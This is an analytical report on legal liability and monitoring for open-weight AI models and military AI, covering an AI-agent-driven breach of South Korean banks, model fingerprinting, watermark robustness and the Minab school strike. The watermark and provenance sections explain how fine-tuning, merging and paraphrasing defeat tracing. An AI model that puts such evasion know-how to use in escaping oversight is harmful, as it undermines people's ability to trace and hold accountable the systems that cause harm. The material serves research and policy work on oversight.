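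Under Choi's argument, a developer could not end the case by pointing out that the model was free, but a claimant would still have to prove carelessness, causation and the other elements of the claim. Ruling out that defence seems right for companies such as Meta and Alibaba, which publish weights partly for commercial reasons and can afford to test them.

The argument is harder to apply to volunteers. They cannot pay for long lawsuits, and Nobel and colleagues fear that broad liability would drive them out and leave the field to large companies. This is the main case for a safe harbour, a rule that protects developers from liability if they meet certain conditions. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) finds limited protections of this kind for donated food and blood. A US federal law protects people who donate food to charities in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or intend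 harm. Most states exempt blood suppliers from strict liability but still let patients sue them for negligence.

Either the liability rule for food or the one for blood could work for model weights. The food rule would protect a volunteer who made an ordinary mistake, but not one who knowingly published a model trained to build weapons. The blood rule would offer less protection, because a claimant could still win by proving ordinary carelessness. A safe harbour could also require developers to test what the model could do after others modify it. Some proposals would accept certification by a private body as proof of compliance.

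Nobel and colleagues would vary liability according to what the developer publishes. Releasing weights or raw training data gives up control permanently, while releasing safety tests, operating records or the instructions that steer a chatbot helps outsiders check the system. Current law may reward the wrong kind of openness, since a developer that publishes only dangerous weights can argue that it no longer controls them, while one that also publishes its safety tests gives claimants evidence. Nobel and colleagues suggest penalties for recklessly distributing high-risk components, combined with safe harbours for publishing information that helps people audit a system.

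This approach also allows for releases that are neither fully open nor fully closed. A developer might let auditors inspect its training data without publishing it, or release weights in a limited form. A court could ask how much control the developer kept and how it used that control. This would fit ordinary negligence law well, but judges would need technical evidence about each arrangement, which would make lawsuits more expensive for both sides.

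Nobel and colleagues also consider hosting providers and businesses that use open models. Courts could hold a hosting provider liable for misuse it could have foreseen and prevented, but the provider might then refuse to host useful models. A US provider would probably also invoke Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what others post. Businesses that use open models could have a "duty to inquire", which would require them to read the available documentation and known security warnings, and to check more thoroughly for riskier uses. Many derivative models have little documentation, so a careful business might have to run its own tests or choose another model.

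### The breaches of South Korean financial firms

Attacks on South Korean banks and other financial firms began in late September 2026. By 14 October they had breached 16 firms and exposed about 100,000 records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). The records included names, contact details and resident registration numbers, which Koreans use as identification. Regulators had found no evidence that the attacker obtained account or card numbers.

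The security company CrowdStrike linked the attacks to ARTEX, an open-source AI agent that tests computer networks for weaknesses. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to models from other developers. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the attacker mainly connected it to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

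Suppose a customer of Shinhan Bank, which lost the data of about 25,000 people, wants compensation. The claim against the attacker is legally the simplest, because breaking into a bank's systems is deliberate wrongdoing. But the customer would have to prove who did it. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike thinks the suspect was probably a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China. That age comes from a CV the suspect asked Claude to write, but the suspect had first entered a birth date that would make them 19. Police found 28 internet addresses linked to the attacks, but the attacker had used most of them to hide the real source.

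A Chinese security engineer known online as Autumn wrote ARTEX. Under Korean law, people can be jointly liable if they carelessly help someone else commit a wrong. The customer would have to show that Autumn had a duty to avoid giving such help, broke that duty and thereby contributed to the breach. The tool's web page has a warning that it is only for learning, research and local testing, not for use on live systems. Autumn could cite this warning as a precaution, but the customer could cite it as proof that Autumn foresaw the misuse. Security testers have legitimate uses for such tools, so a court would probably want further evidence, such as features mainly useful to criminals.

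The claim against DeepSeek would be weaker. South Korea's product liability law covers movable goods, which probably excludes downloaded software, so the customer would have to prove negligence. That means showing that a careful developer would have withheld V4.1-Flash or made it safer, and that doing so would have prevented the breach. The attacker also used other models, which would help DeepSeek argue that the breach would have happened anyway.

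Lee does not report whether the attacker downloaded the DeepSeek weights or used a hosting service. Only a hosting service could have noticed the attack, so if the attacker used one, the customer could ask why it did not intervene. The customer could ask the developers of the other models the same question if the attacker used those models through the developers' services, but would still have to show that those sessions contributed to the breach.

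Foreseeability may be easier to prove in later cases. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October, linked ARTEX and DeepSeek to a second campaign against several important targets. If Autumn and DeepSeek now released new versions without changes, they would find it harder to claim that they could not have expected such attacks.

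The bank is the easiest party to sue. 조 (2026), in *은행권 '해킹 피해'에 집단소송 움직임…1인당 배상액 얼마나*, explains that customers can claim up to 3 million won each under South Korea's data protection law without proving the exact loss. After a leak, the bank has to prove that it was not at fault. The customer does not need to know which model the attacker used. According to Park, regulators had found security failings, including missing software updates, at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed. If Shinhan was among them, it would have trouble proving that it had been careful.

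The customer might still get little or nothing. Courts have often awarded 100,000 won (roughly 75 dollars) per person in such cases. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to award damages over a leak at another company, because the law does not require compensation when there was clearly no harm. 이데일리's *신한은행 개인정보유출 피해 고객, 집단 손배소 추진* (2026) reports that Shinhan's customers had not yet lost money when they began organising a lawsuit for distress.

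South Korean courts generally compensate only the people who join a lawsuit. A 2014 leak at three card companies affected about 20 million people, but only several hundred thousand received 100,000 won each after five years in court, according to *"10만원 받으면 끝인가"...銀해킹 계기 '전면 집단소송법' 부상* (이, 2026). If 2% of Shinhan's 25,000 affected customers sued and won the same amount, the bank would pay 50 million won, compared with 2.5 billion won if the award covered all of them.

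Lawmakers are working on a class action law that would include every victim who does not opt out and let claimants obtain internal company records. Business groups warn that a single lawsuit could bankrupt a small company. The law would give banks a much stronger reason to update their systems, but it would not make the attacker, Autumn or DeepSeek easier to sue.

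## What can be monitored after weights are published?

Someone who sues over harm from an openly released model needs to know which model was involved, who changed it and who ran it. Most of the evidence for this never reaches the developer. As the UK AI Security Institute warned in July 2026, people can run copies on private systems "beyond monitoring". Other parties can still see part of what happens, but how much depends on whether they are looking for copies of the weights, derivatives, uses or harms.

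| What to watch | Who can see it | What escapes them |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Hubs, which count downloads and can record who asks for access | Copies that people pass on privately or through file-sharing |
| Derivatives | Anyone, once the modifier publishes the model | Private derivatives, and published ones with a missing or false origin |
| Uses | Hosting services and deployers, through accounts and logs | Everything on a private machine |
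| Harms | Victims, police, security companies, journalists | Harms that nobody notices or connects to a model |

Download counts are a poor measure of use, because automated systems may fetch the same file many times, while a company can download a model once and run it for thousands of customers. Harms are sometimes easier to trace than uses. In the South Korean bank breaches, investigators identified the models the attacker had used by working back from the attacks.

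Companies that run their own models find monitoring difficult too. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with people from government, industry and universities. Participants said that there were no trusted standards for what to measure, that monitoring was expensive, and that logs were scattered across many servers. One said open-weight models were "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

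### Tracing a derivative to its base model

The easiest place to look for a derivative's origin is its model card, the description published with it on a hub. Chae and colleagues found a card for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, and 376 of the cards had safety fields. But many safety sections only warned that the model might produce harmful content, without explaining how the developer had tested it. Popular models were no better documented than others. The cards also rarely disclosed in any standard form whether a model had been trained on another model's outputs, so a company building on it could not tell where the model's refusals or faults came from.

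When the model card is missing or wrong, an investigator has to test the model itself. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether someone made a suspect model from a given base model or trained it independently. The investigator is typically the base model's owner and has its weights, but may only be able to query the suspect model through an API.

If the investigator has both sets of weights, they can compare them directly. Training usually starts from random values, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they learn from similar data. Fine-tuning normally changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its base model than to any other. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that use such similarities and a method that reconstructs a family tree of models from their weights alone.

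Without the suspect model's weights, the investigator has to compare behaviour by finding questions that the base model answers in an unusual way and checking whether the suspect gives similar answers. *Stemma* (2026) tests one such method on seven families of models. Each family has two source models and six variants, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled ones. Pairing each of the 14 source models with the other 55 models gives 770 pairs, of which 98 are related.

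*Stemma* reports, among other measures, the share of related pairs a method finds when it wrongly matches only 1% of unrelated pairs. The limit is strict because a false accusation can have serious legal and reputational consequences, but it would still be too loose for searching a whole hub. Among the 672 unrelated pairs in the test, a 1% error rate means about seven false matches. Among two million models, it would mean about 20,000 for every base model. A match in behaviour is therefore a good reason to ask for the weights, but not enough evidence to accuse anyone.

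Researchers also need pairs of models whose relationship they already know, and the easiest to find are those that the people who modified the models have declared. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, relies on the base-model field in Hugging Face's model descriptions. People who fill in that field are not hiding their model's origin, so good results on their models do not show that a method would catch someone who disguised it.

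Casper and colleagues list other gaps. Existing methods mostly assume that a model has one parent, although many models are merges of several, and these methods cannot accurately measure how much each parent contributed. Distilled models are hard to trace because they need not inherit any weights from the model they learned from. Mapping an entire hub would take millions of comparisons, and perhaps thousands of new models are added each day.

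The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though people can evade it. The institute expects the main obstacle to be getting hubs to adopt them. Developers have shown little interest so far. Casper and colleagues examined reports on ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found no mention of any method for tracing models, although some developers may use one without saying so.

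### How watermarks work

A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer adds so that it does not have to rely on accidental similarities. Some watermarks identify the model. The developer can make a secret pattern of tiny changes to the weights and later look for that pattern in a suspect's weights. It can also train the model to respond unusually to a secret prompt and check for that response through an API.

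Other watermarks identify the text that a model writes. A language model produces text one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. In a common method, a secret key divides the possible tokens into a "green" and a "red" list at each step, and the software makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If a fraction γ of all tokens is green, an unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT of them. The detector measures how far the actual number G is above that:

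z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

For example, if a quarter of tokens are green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. A count of 80 is 4.9 standard deviations above that average (z = 4.9), which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

The provider of a closed model can add this step in the software that runs the model. With open weights, users choose their own software and can leave the step out, so the developer has to build the preference for green tokens into the weights, usually by training a copy of the model to imitate the watermarked version's token probabilities. The copy then writes watermarked text whatever software runs it.

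### How watermarks get lost

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether such marks survive common changes to open models. They put watermarks into Llama 2 7B, modified the model and had each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. They set the detector to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts. The table gives the share of marked passages the detector found for the trained green-list watermark and for GaussMark, which adds a secret pattern to some of the weights that can be detected in the text the model writes.

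| Change to the model | Green-list watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Merging equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

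Quantization and pruning do little damage to the watermark because they are meant to keep the model's behaviour the same. Fine-tuning on ordinary text teaches the model to choose words without the hidden preference, and merging dilutes that preference. When the unmarked original made up most of the merged model, the detector found the green-list watermark in only 4% of passages, which is no better than its error rate on unmarked text. Fine-tuning or merging can remove the watermark by accident, for example when a company fine-tunes a model for its own products without knowing the watermark is there.

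*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses with a stricter detector, which mistakenly flags only 1% of unmarked texts. Before fine-tuning, the detector recognised about 98% of English texts from marked versions of Llama 3.1 8B. After fine-tuning on a subject such as mathematics or a language such as German, detection fell to roughly 15–25% for text in that subject or language and 28–40% for other text.

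Scharff and colleagues also developed a way to help the mark survive merging. During training, they repeatedly blend the marked model with the unmarked original in random proportions, then adjust the marked model until the blend also produces marked text. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Merging two fine-tuned versions restored some of the signal that fine-tuning had weakened. The technique helps prevent accidental loss of the mark, but it does not stop fine-tuning from damaging it.

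People can also weaken a text watermark by paraphrasing or translating the text, whatever model wrote it, so the absence of a mark proves very little. Finding a mark identifies the model but not the person who used it, because every downloaded copy normally carries the same mark. A fraud victim could learn that a marked model wrote an email, but not which of its users sent it.

### What hubs can see and do

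Hubs are best placed to monitor copies and published derivatives. They can see which account uploaded a model, and they can require users to identify themselves or accept terms before downloading it. Tse and colleagues regard hubs and deployers as the main remaining points of control once weights are public. Hubs could also check models' origins automatically. Comparing each new upload with the 200 or so models that account for nearly half of Hugging Face's downloads would take far less computation than comparing every model with every other, and it would expose many missing or false origin entries. The hub would then need to let modifiers dispute wrong matches.

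Finding harmful models is harder than finding related ones. A hub would have to run each model, and sometimes fine-tune it, to find out what it can do. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Yet a participant in the NIST workshops said many organisations were not monitoring for such uses of fine-tuned models.

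Taking a model down doesn't remove the copies people already have, as Meta found with its first Llama model. The UK AI Security Institute argues that stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread, and that developers can offer a safer replacement to reduce demand for the old version. Takedowns probably work best for very large models, which few people can store and share easily, and when the hosting site acts within hours of publication. Small models spread too easily for a takedown to achieve much.

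### Hosting services, cloud providers and deployers

A cloud provider that only rents out computers can monitor less than a hosting service, which can record customers' requests and close their accounts. The provider knows who pays and how much computing power they use, but normally not what they ask the model. Its most useful check is to verify the identity of customers who rent enough hardware to run or retrain a very large model.

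Deployers know what a product is for and hear complaints from its users, but the developer learns about problems only if deployers share what they find. Rao and colleagues describe legal obstacles to this sharing. Activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot share without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. Companies also don't always know which AI services their staff use, since employees may use them on personal accounts or devices. Proposals to make firms disclose which models they run would help only with the models those firms know about.

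Tse and colleagues suggest that developers also look for indirect signals. For example, if criminals start using closed models for a new kind of fraud, others are probably trying the same with downloaded ones. This inference is reasonable but incomplete. People blocked by closed services are the most likely to switch to a model on their own computer, and what they do there may look quite different from the abuse that closed providers detect.

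### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal harms without access to the user's machine. Rao and colleagues name three public collections: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Incident Tracker. All three can record an event without a developer's logs, so they can cover open models as well as closed ones.

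Each database has its own criteria for what to include, and no central body receives reports and acts on them. Workshop participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They also complained that the databases depended heavily on news coverage. A dramatic cyberattack is likely to be included, but a harm that affects thousands of people slightly may go unrecorded because no single victim notices a pattern.

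A good report is harder to write when the model is open, because the person reporting may know only the name of an app, while investigators need to know the base model, the derivative and the hosting service.

### Would it be worth watching private machines?

Closing the largest gap in monitoring would require watching what people do with models on their own computers. Many people run models locally to keep their data private. A hospital, for example, may want to summarise patient records without sending them to another company. Reporting each request to the developer would remove that privacy.

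Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents which found that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help others identify its user, even with names removed. Anthropic's monitoring tool Clio reduces this risk by reporting general patterns across many conversations. But these summaries are less useful for investigating a particular crime, and Clio cannot determine a user's intent with certainty.

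General monitoring of private machines would also catch few serious offenders, because criminals could run the weights with software that sends no reports. Developers could try to prevent this by making a model run only on approved hardware, but Casper and colleagues expect that to be useful only in niche cases, and a model with such a lock would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. The monitoring would therefore greatly reduce privacy while mostly covering people who had no reason to avoid it. Checks at hosting services are easier to justify, because the service already handles the requests and can limit closer review to accounts that show signs of abuse.

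### What outsiders can learn from the weights

Open release makes it harder to monitor users but much easier to examine the model. Outsiders who test a closed model usually see only its answers, and the provider can change or withdraw it during their research. With published weights, they can keep a fixed copy, repeat each other's experiments and study the calculations that produce an answer. They can also fine-tune the model to find out how dangerous it could become. The UK AI Security Institute considers audits with full access to a model and filtering of training data the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open weights. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available.

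This kind of inspection is most useful for judging developers and modifiers. An auditor can check whether a model's safeguards are as strong as its developer claimed, or whether a modified version has lost them. The weights contain no record of who used a copy or for what, so inspection cannot replace the missing usage logs.

Weights alone also do not reveal how a developer trained a model. The Swiss Apertus project publishes its data, code and intermediate versions, which Xu and colleagues say lets outsiders retrace every stage described in their report on Apertus 1.5. Developers that want to keep their data private could in theory use cryptography to prove that they excluded certain material, but Casper and colleagues consider this far too expensive for large models at present.

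Outside scrutiny also depends on people with the skills, computing power and legal freedom to do it. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their safeguards in good faith. Such a promise would require little of a developer and would make it safer for researchers to publish the faults they find.

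## Who answers for unlawful harm in which military AI played a part?

Anyone can examine a model once its weights are public, but outsiders rarely see the software an armed force uses or the records of its use. They depend on international law, military discipline and the courts to hold someone to account for an unlawful attack. Under international law, a state can be responsible for what its forces did, a person can be guilty of a war crime, and a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. These three forms of responsibility are older than AI and have no special rules for it.

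The first question is whether the attack was unlawful, which civilian deaths alone do not prove. Three rules matter most. Distinction allows forces to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks that the attacker expects to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out these rules. The US has not joined it but accepts much of its content as customary law, which binds all states. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that the duty to verify covers the whole targeting process, including when a decision-support system classifies possible targets.

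### What each route requires

| Route | Who answers | State of mind to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | None, unless the broken rule itself requires one | Few courts can hear the claim |
| Individual criminal responsibility | The person who ordered or carried out the attack | Intent and knowledge; some courts accept recklessness | An honest mistake is usually a defence |
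| Command responsibility | The military commander | Knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes | A subordinate must have committed a crime |

State responsibility is the easiest to prove. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a claimant has to show that the conduct is attributable to the state and broke one of its international obligations. Whatever soldiers do on duty is attributable to their state, so the claimant doesn't have to identify which officer or program made the mistake. The state then owes reparation, which can include compensation.

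Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks the rule of distinction. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* treats the rule as objective, meaning the target must actually be military, but adds that the US accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that it is. This dispute matters less for the rule on precautions, which concerns what the attacker did to check the target. A state can break that rule by acting on an AI system's output without comparing it with current information, even if its officers sincerely believed the output.

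Finding a court is harder. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears only disputes between states that have accepted its authority, and victims cannot bring cases there themselves. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew misread information from the ship's computerised air-defence system, Aegis. Iran sued at the ICJ, and in a 1996 settlement the US paid 61.8 million dollars for 248 Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. Iran had relied partly on a 1955 friendship treaty that gave the court authority over such disputes, but the US has since ended that treaty.

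### Why an honest error is rarely a war crime

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can convict someone of attacking civilians only if they did so intentionally. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, generally requires both intent and knowledge. Suppose a decision-support system labels a bakery as an ammunition store, an analyst accepts the label and a commander approves the strike. The developer meant to build working software, and the analyst and commander meant to destroy ammunition. Each may have been careless, but none intended to attack civilians.

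The case is harder when officers know how often the system is wrong. If they know that one in ten of its targets is civilian and they strike 100 of them without checking, they can be almost certain of hitting civilians. But for any single strike, they believe the target is probably military. Under the Rome Statute, people intend a consequence if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and a one-in-ten chance is well short of that standard.

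A court that accepted recklessness could convict these officers, because they consciously took an unjustified risk. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) questions whether this standard deserves the wide acceptance it seems to have. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) warns that if recklessness counts as intent, lawful attacks could become crimes. For example, the law permits an officer to bomb an arms factory knowing that people next door will die, if their deaths are not excessive. The objection is weaker if recklessness applies only to whether the target is military, because the officer who bombs the factory knows that it is, whereas the officers who skip the checks don't know what they are hitting.

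Command responsibility seems better suited to failures of supervision. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty if they should have known that subordinates were committing crimes or about to, and failed to take reasonable measures. Just Security applies a stricter test, conscious disregard of clear information, but the Statute reserves that test for civilian superiors. The more basic difficulty is that a subordinate must have committed a crime. A program cannot commit one, and an operator who honestly trusted it probably didn't. Command responsibility becomes more useful if operators repeatedly approve strikes recklessly and their commander lets them continue, but only if the court treats recklessness as a crime.

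Military discipline has a lower threshold. Under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, a service member commits dereliction of duty by negligently failing to perform a duty they knew or should have known about. Just Security calls this the most realistic charge for a careless targeting error. But it applies only to people in uniform, and the armed forces decide whether to bring it. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. *“Mistakes” in War* cites a general's statement to the Senate that the strike was a mistake. The military disciplined 16 people administratively, and nobody faced a criminal trial.

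### The responsibility gap

These criminal tests look for a guilty mind, and some philosophers argue that with learning machines there may be nobody to blame even morally. Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour.
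2. A learning machine changes its own rules in use, so neither its makers nor its users can fully foresee or control what it does.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible, because it cannot be punished in any meaningful sense.
4. Some of the harm it causes is therefore nobody's responsibility.
5. Waging war justly requires that someone can be responsible for each death.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such machines as weapons.

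Matthias argued for the gap in general, while the last two steps come from Sparrow, who considered the programmer, the commander and the machine in turn. He argued that a programmer who has warned the armed forces that the weapon may choose badly is not to blame for its choice, and that a commander is not fully to blame for a choice the orders did not determine. He compared the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for the commander to bear full responsibility but isn't mature enough to bear it either.

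In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputed the second premise. He argued that commanders control whether an autonomous weapon causes harm, even though they cannot predict everything it will do. They decide whether to send it, where and for how long, and the harm would not happen if they held it back. Commanders have always had this kind of control over human soldiers, whose choices they can't fully predict either.

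This reply works well when the risk is known. A commander who sends an unreliable weapon into a crowded city has taken a risk with other people's lives, and not knowing who will die is a poor excuse. The reply works less well if the weapon behaved reliably in every reasonable test and then failed in a way nobody could have expected. But human soldiers and ordinary machines also cause some harm that is nobody's fault, so Sparrow would need to explain why such accidents rule out autonomous weapons in particular.

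Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that responsibility has several parts: an act can reflect someone's character, a person can owe others an explanation, and people can blame or correct whoever did wrong. One part may apply when another doesn't. For example, an officer who could not have foreseen a failure can still owe the victims an explanation of why the armed force used the system. Tigard also thinks people can hold a machine accountable in a limited sense, by correcting or restricting it. That may prevent another death, but it doesn't give the victims' families an explanation or compensation.

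Both replies concern moral responsibility and do not change criminal law. A commander can be morally to blame for taking a risk without having the intent that a war crime requires. The gap matters less for decision-support systems than for autonomous weapons, because a person approves each target. With decision-support systems, the difficulty is usually finding out what that person knew and could have checked.

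### Should states pay without proof of fault?

Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes making states strictly liable, without the need to find a guilty person, for serious violations of the law of armed conflict by their autonomous weapons. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Criminal law would still deal with people who act deliberately. In a later article with the same main title (2022), Crootof extended the idea to all civilian harm in war, whether lawful or not and whatever the weapon.

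The 2016 proposal would supply an identifiable party and a consequence, two of the four conditions of accountability. It would give a state a reason to test its weapons, since the state could no longer avoid paying by blaming the machine. The claimant would still need information to show that the attack was unlawful and that an autonomous weapon was involved. The second requirement leads to odd results, because a family would have a claim if a drone had chosen the target itself but not if an officer had approved a bad recommendation from software. The later version removes both requirements, but states are even less likely to accept it.

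Money alone might also be a weak deterrent. The Vincennes settlement paid about $249,000 per victim. At that rate, an attack that killed 156 people would cost about $39 million, very little compared with an American military budget of hundreds of billions. But payment would at least establish that the victims were owed something, and a regular claims procedure would leave a public record of where a weapon had failed.

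### Suing the US government and its contractors

Victims have little chance of forcing the US to pay through its own courts. Sovereign immunity means people can sue the government only where it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act (1946) allows many negligence claims, but it excludes claims arising from the armed forces' combatant activities in time of war. It also excludes claims over injuries suffered in a foreign country and over decisions that involve policy judgement. A foreign victim of an air strike would probably face all three exclusions.

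A claim against the company that supplied the technology faces similar problems. Relatives of people aboard the Iranian airliner sued both the US and the makers of Aegis, whose design they blamed for the crew's mistake. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims. It applied the combatant-activities exception to the government and held that allowing the claims against the companies would defeat the exception's purpose. The case is probably the closest precedent for a lawsuit against a supplier of targeting software.

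Contractors have a second defence from Boyle v. United Technologies (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash because, his father argued, the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. The Supreme Court ruled that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
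- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The first condition is hard to meet with AI. The government can approve the exact position of a hatch, but it rarely specifies how a model should turn an image into a label. It is more likely to set an accuracy target, which a court might not consider precise enough. A supplier of a general-purpose model that the military buys ready-made would find the defence even harder to use. The third condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose their test results, because a company that hides a known weakness loses its protection.

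Hencely v. Fluor limits how far a connection to combat protects contractors from lawsuits. In 2016 an Afghan man who worked for a Fluor subcontractor made a bomb inside the US base at Bagram and blew himself up. Army investigators concluded that Fluor had failed to supervise him properly. Winston Hencely, a soldier severely injured in the blast, sued the company for negligence. Lower courts dismissed the case because the work was part of the military's combatant activities. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2026 and allowed the claim because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely sued over.

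For AI suppliers, the distinction probably depends on whether they did what the armed force asked. A company that skipped tests required by its contract would resemble Fluor, while one whose software worked as the military had specified could still rely on Boyle. The wording of the contract therefore matters to victims, who have no part in writing it and may not be allowed to read it.

Al Shimari v. CACI shows that a contractor can lose in court, though only after years of litigation. Three Iraqi men sued CACI in 2008 over torture at the Abu Ghraib prison, where the company had supplied interrogators. In November 2024 a federal jury ordered CACI to pay them $42 million, and the company appealed. The men sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over a few serious and clearly defined violations of international law. Torture is one of these violations, but a negligent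 targeting error almost certainly isn't, so the verdict does little to help victims of a mistaken strike.

### Germany and the Kunduz air strike

Germany faced criminal and civil claims over an air strike that a German officer ordered near Kunduz in September 2009. The Taliban had stolen two fuel tankers, and Colonel Georg Klein called in American jets to bomb them. An informant had said that only insurgents were present, but many of the roughly 100 people killed were civilians who had come for fuel. Federal prosecutors closed their investigation in 2010 because Klein had believed he was attacking insurgents.

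The government paid 5,000 dollars for each of about 100 people killed or seriously injured, as voluntary help and without accepting liability. Relatives sued for more, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against them in 2016. It held that the ordinary law on state liability did not cover combat abroad, and that Klein had not breached his duties in any case. In Hanan v. Germany (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that the criminal investigation had been adequate. Klein had relied on an informant rather than a program, but an officer who relied on software would probably raise the same defence. German judges would then need to decide which checks of the software's output were reasonable, and the answer would depend on records that the armed forces hold.

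### What is established about the Minab strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. The city's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). Iranian state media gave higher figures.

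Public evidence shows that the building was a school and looked like one. It had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images and found that a fence was built between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were gone, and the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

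The evidence that an American missile hit the school is also strong. ProPublica reports that the investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and that Iranian media later showed Tomahawk fragments. Only the US was known to have Tomahawks in this war. Shalev reports that in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command (CENTCOM), which oversaw the war, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Accounts still differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school.

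### What officials have reportedly found

Why it happened is less certain, because most of the information comes from unnamed officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon had not published by mid-October. They told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the school a military target when it passed the data to CENTCOM.

Reports disagree about whether anyone planning the strike had reason to doubt this label. The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that the note was missed and the relevant systems were not connected. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three people told CNN that the military's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that these were ignored for "expediency".

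Testimony from a former DIA analyst, discussed in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026), suggests that the problem was much wider. He said in a television documentary that analysts routinely warned their superiors about records that had gone years without review, although internal rules required a new check every three to five years. If he is right, the agency knew its database was unreliable even if nobody remembered this particular school.

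### Did AI play a part?

In March, officials thought AI was unlikely to have caused the error, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* and Just Security. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. Six months later, officials involved in the unreleased review gave Bloomberg a longer list of causes, which Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. Erfan's headline goes further than these findings, in which AI is one of several causes.

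The earlier and later accounts can both be true. AI may not have mislabelled the school, since the wrong label was already in the database, but officers may have relied on AI for work that human analysts would otherwise have done. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that this reliance is the main danger. Software can quickly turn old data into a list of targets, and the people who approve the list have less time to question where an entry came from.

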